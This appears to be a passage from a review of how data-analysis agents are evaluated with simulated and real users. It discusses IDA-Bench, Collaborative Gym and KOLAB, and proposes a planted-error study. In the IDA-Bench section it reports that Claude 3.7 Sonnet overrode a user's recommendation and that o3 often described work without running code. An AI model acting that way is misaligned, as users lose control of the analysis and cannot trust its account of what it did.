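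The benchmark tests whether an agent asks about a missing definition, which is an important part of staged analysis. But a cutoff that reproduces the article's number isn't necessarily the one its author used. An agent that chose $2 million, stated its choice clearly and calculated the correlation correctly could still fail. The benchmark also leaves out users who change their minds and requests such as "Give me some insights about this data", so it doesn't cover cases like the coffee survey.

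### IDA-Bench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the simulated user a more active role in *IDA-Bench*. They started with 15,108 recent Kaggle notebooks, selected 25 that could run correctly and had a clear result to measure, and turned each into a prediction task, such as forecasting a store's sales.

A language model turned each notebook into a script for the simulated user. The script contains the goal and six to ten "insights", such as how to treat outliers or which new columns to create. The user, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reveals these step by step and objects if the agent contradicts them. The agent succeeds if its predictions are at least as accurate as those of the original notebook. IDA-Bench scores only the final predictions, while LongDS-Bench checks every turn.

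| Model | Valid submissions | Matched or beat the notebook | Average turns with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 18.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12% | 4% | 9.7 |

Three models tied at 40% (10 of the 25 tasks), despite working in very different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often went ahead without waiting for instructions. In one case, it dismissed the user's recommendation and submitted results from an earlier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept restating its plan and asking for approval, and sometimes ran out of turns before it finished. An agent can therefore fail by stopping to consult the user too often or too rarely.

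Some agents also stuck with a bad first attempt. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 predicted a simple median in the first round and kept using medians instead of building a better model. An early result in a staged analysis can help the user refine the question, but only if the agent will replace it.

Some failures had little to do with collaboration. A column name with the wrong capitalization could make a submission invalid, and DeepSeek-R1 once submitted only the first 20 rows of its predictions. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model on ConDABench, came last here because it often described work without writing or running any code. This reversal suggests that the harness and the test format can matter as much as the model.

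These published scores cover models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well agents work in late 2026. The main results of ConDABench and IDA-Bench show how well agents cope with interaction. They don't compare staged and one-shot versions of the same agent, so they don't show whether interaction improves the outcome.

### An early comparison with real users

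*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison earlier, with both simulated and real users. Shen and colleagues later used its environment for their travel-planning simulation. The environment also included 110 data-analysis tasks, in which the agent had to draw a conclusion from one or more tables. The simulated user had background knowledge about the data that the agent lacked.

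GPT-4o scored 0.408 working alone, 0.311 with a simulated user, and 0.434 with the simulated user and a planning step. These scores leave out unfinished tasks, and GPT-4o finished 99.1% of the tasks alone but only 89.1% with the user and the planning step. If unfinished tasks count as zero, it scored higher alone (0.408 × 0.991 = 0.404) than with the user and the planning step (0.434 × 0.891 = 0.387).

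The results with real people looked much better. Ninety-nine people used the GPT-4o agent with the planning step in 150 sessions, 50 of them on data analysis. Every session produced a finished result. In data analysis, users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 62% to 86%) and rated their satisfaction at 4.06 out of 5.

However, users were judging work they had helped to produce, and nobody compared their conclusions with a known correct answer. The agent working alone had only the user's first request, while the joint analysis could also cover questions the user thought of along the way. The preference is good evidence that the joint result suited users better, but not that its numbers were more often right.

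### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users make large tests affordable, and they can seem realistic. When Shao and colleagues showed people pairs of sessions and asked which session had a simulated user, those who chose one were right 57% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The agents also failed in similar ways with real and simulated users. But a simulated user can write convincing messages and still notice errors far more or less often than a person would.

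The simulated user in ConDABench never challenges a wrong answer, while the one in IDA-Bench has a script to compare with the agent's work. Real users fall somewhere in between. Whether a stopping point is worth having depends largely on how often users notice a problem, and the simulation fixes that rate in advance.

Simulated users also tend to know what they want before the conversation begins, so the agent only has to draw out their preferences. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the agent didn't even have to do that, because the request already gave the number of travelers, the number of cities, the preferred food and the budget, and the user's additional information only repeated them. Shen and colleagues suggest that future simulations give users knowledge the model could not get by itself.

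Simulated users also differ from real users in patience. A simulated user can answer 30 rounds of questions without tiring, and calculating a usability drop from a fixed limit means treating everyone as equally patient. With real users, the agents in Collaborative Gym finished every task because people pushed the work to completion, but in other settings a person might leave after one confusing reply.

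Simulated users remain useful for finding agents that loop, ignore corrections or ask the same question twice. A team can run hundreds of simulated sessions overnight after every change to its agent, but it shouldn't use them to estimate how many errors real users will catch.

### Recordings of professional work

More recently, *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. The recordings last more than 115 hours and include what people did in other software, so they show how people use an agent's work after it leaves the chat. For example, an architect rebuilt a floor plan from Claude in a design program and fixed the lobby while doing so.

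The researchers labeled 692 cases where a professional responded to an agent's output. The professionals used the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. Lawyers modified 41% of outputs, about twice the rate of any other group. In the sciences and in computer and mathematical work, professionals used 79% of outputs unchanged.

The labels show what people did with the output but not whether it was correct, so a high adoption rate could mean that the agent did good work or that people didn't check it carefully. If a manager copies "South spends 25% more" into a presentation without knowing about the zeros, that counts as adoption.

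Hayati and colleagues then tested whether current models could predict these reactions. Each model received a recording up to the point where the agent delivered its output, and predicted whether the professional would use, modify or reject it. In 71% of the cases where professionals rejected the output, Gemini 3.1 Pro had predicted that they would use it unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better overall but were also unreliable, and giving models more of the recording did not consistently improve the predictions.

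The models were also poor at predicting satisfaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted an average of 4.83 for steps that professionals rated 1 out of 5, and 4.95 for steps they rated 5. GPT-6 Astra's predictions, on a smaller set of cases, had the strongest correlation with the real ratings, at only 0.38. Always guessing the most common rating gave a smaller average error than any model's predictions.

These results are a reason to doubt a simulated user's satisfaction ratings, or its decision to accept a report, unless someone has compared them with real people's. The evidence is indirect, because predicting a stranger's reaction from a video is a different task from playing a user with a script.

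### Why satisfaction can rise without accuracy

Real people usually rate their satisfaction before they learn whether their conclusion was right, so someone who never noticed the misread zeros has no reason to give the agent a lower rating.

People can also value a way of working apart from its results. Shao and colleagues had 20 professional data analysts try two versions of the same agent, one that required the user and agent to take turns and one that let either act at any time. Analysts rated their satisfaction at 3.55 out of 5 with strict turns and 4.25 without them. Their ratings of the results barely differed, at 0.79 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the controlled experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, participants felt more in control with staged interfaces, though the study found no clear gain in correctness.

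Approving each stage may also make people more satisfied with the result and lead them to trust it more, even if they missed an error.

Ratings may also be too high to separate good sessions from bad ones. In KOLAB, professionals rated their collaboration with the agent 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 85% of sessions, which leaves little room for a better agent to score higher.

Satisfaction can also fall when accuracy rises, because a question about the zeros interrupts the user even when it prevents a mistake. A team still needs to measure satisfaction, since people will stop using an agent they dislike, but should report it separately from accuracy.

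### A test a team could run

A team can test whether staging helps its users by planting known errors and seeing which users catch them with each of two versions of an agent. Both versions use the same model, tools and data. The one-shot version runs to the end, delivers a report and then answers follow-up questions. The staged version stops after cleaning the data and again after defining the main measure. Both should show the same record of assumptions, or the team can't tell whether a difference comes from the stops or from the extra information.

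The planted errors should resemble those that agents make in practice. For a spending survey, they could include:

| Planted error | How a participant could find it |
|---|---|
| The agent counts skipped questions as zero spending | The questionnaire explains the code |
| A join duplicates some customers | The number of rows goes up |
| The agent leaves out customers whose region has a second spelling | A list of values shows both spellings |
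| The agent compares total spending when the request was for the average | The definition doesn't match the request |

The harness makes the agent commit the same errors at the same points in both versions. Participants must have the material they need to find each error. Some tasks should contain no planted errors, because otherwise a participant who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

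A drawback of forcing the errors is that a good staged agent might have asked about the zeros and avoided the mistake. The team should also run a second set of tasks with the same traps in the data but leave the agent free to handle them. The forced errors measure how well users catch mistakes, while the free runs measure how well the user and agent do together.

The team then assigns people at random to one version. They should be the people who would use the agent in practice, with no more warning about errors than they would normally get. Nobody should give them hints during the task. The main measures are:

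- **Errors caught:** the share of planted errors that participants identify, along with the number of false alarms.
- **Time:** the minutes participants spend working, with time spent waiting for the agent counted separately.
- **Correct conclusions:** whether the participant's final answer is right, whatever the agent's report says.
- **Explanation:** what participants can explain after closing the report, such as how they treated the zeros and what would reverse the result.

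Graders who don't know which version a participant used should score the explanations. The team can also ask participants how confident they are before revealing the correct answer. If the staged version makes people more confident in wrong conclusions, that is a serious problem, even if they prefer it.

Small tests can easily miss a useful difference. Suppose people catch 40% of the errors in a one-shot report and 60% with the staged version. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 97 independent observations per version. With four errors per person, about 25 people would provide that many observations, but they wouldn't be independent, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch another. A correlation of 0.3 between errors raises the requirement by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to about 46 people per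 version. With ten people per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

If the team also records each participant's current conclusion at every stopping point, it can calculate Shen and colleagues' measures for the staged version with real users and see when those users give up, instead of assuming a limit.

The better version may depend on the work. If users of the staged agent reach correct conclusions no more often but explain their conclusions much better, the stops may be worthwhile for a new dataset but a waste of time for a monthly revenue table. If they catch more errors but still don't reach correct conclusions more often, the team should check what happened after each correction. The agent may not have applied the correction to later steps, or the errors may not have affected the answer.

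Tests with planted errors require a fixed correct answer, so they can't measure whether staging leads people to ask better questions. To test that, the team can give other participants a vague brief, such as finding out what the survey means for the business, and let them choose what to investigate. People who know the business can then judge the questions and findings without knowing which version of the agent was used.
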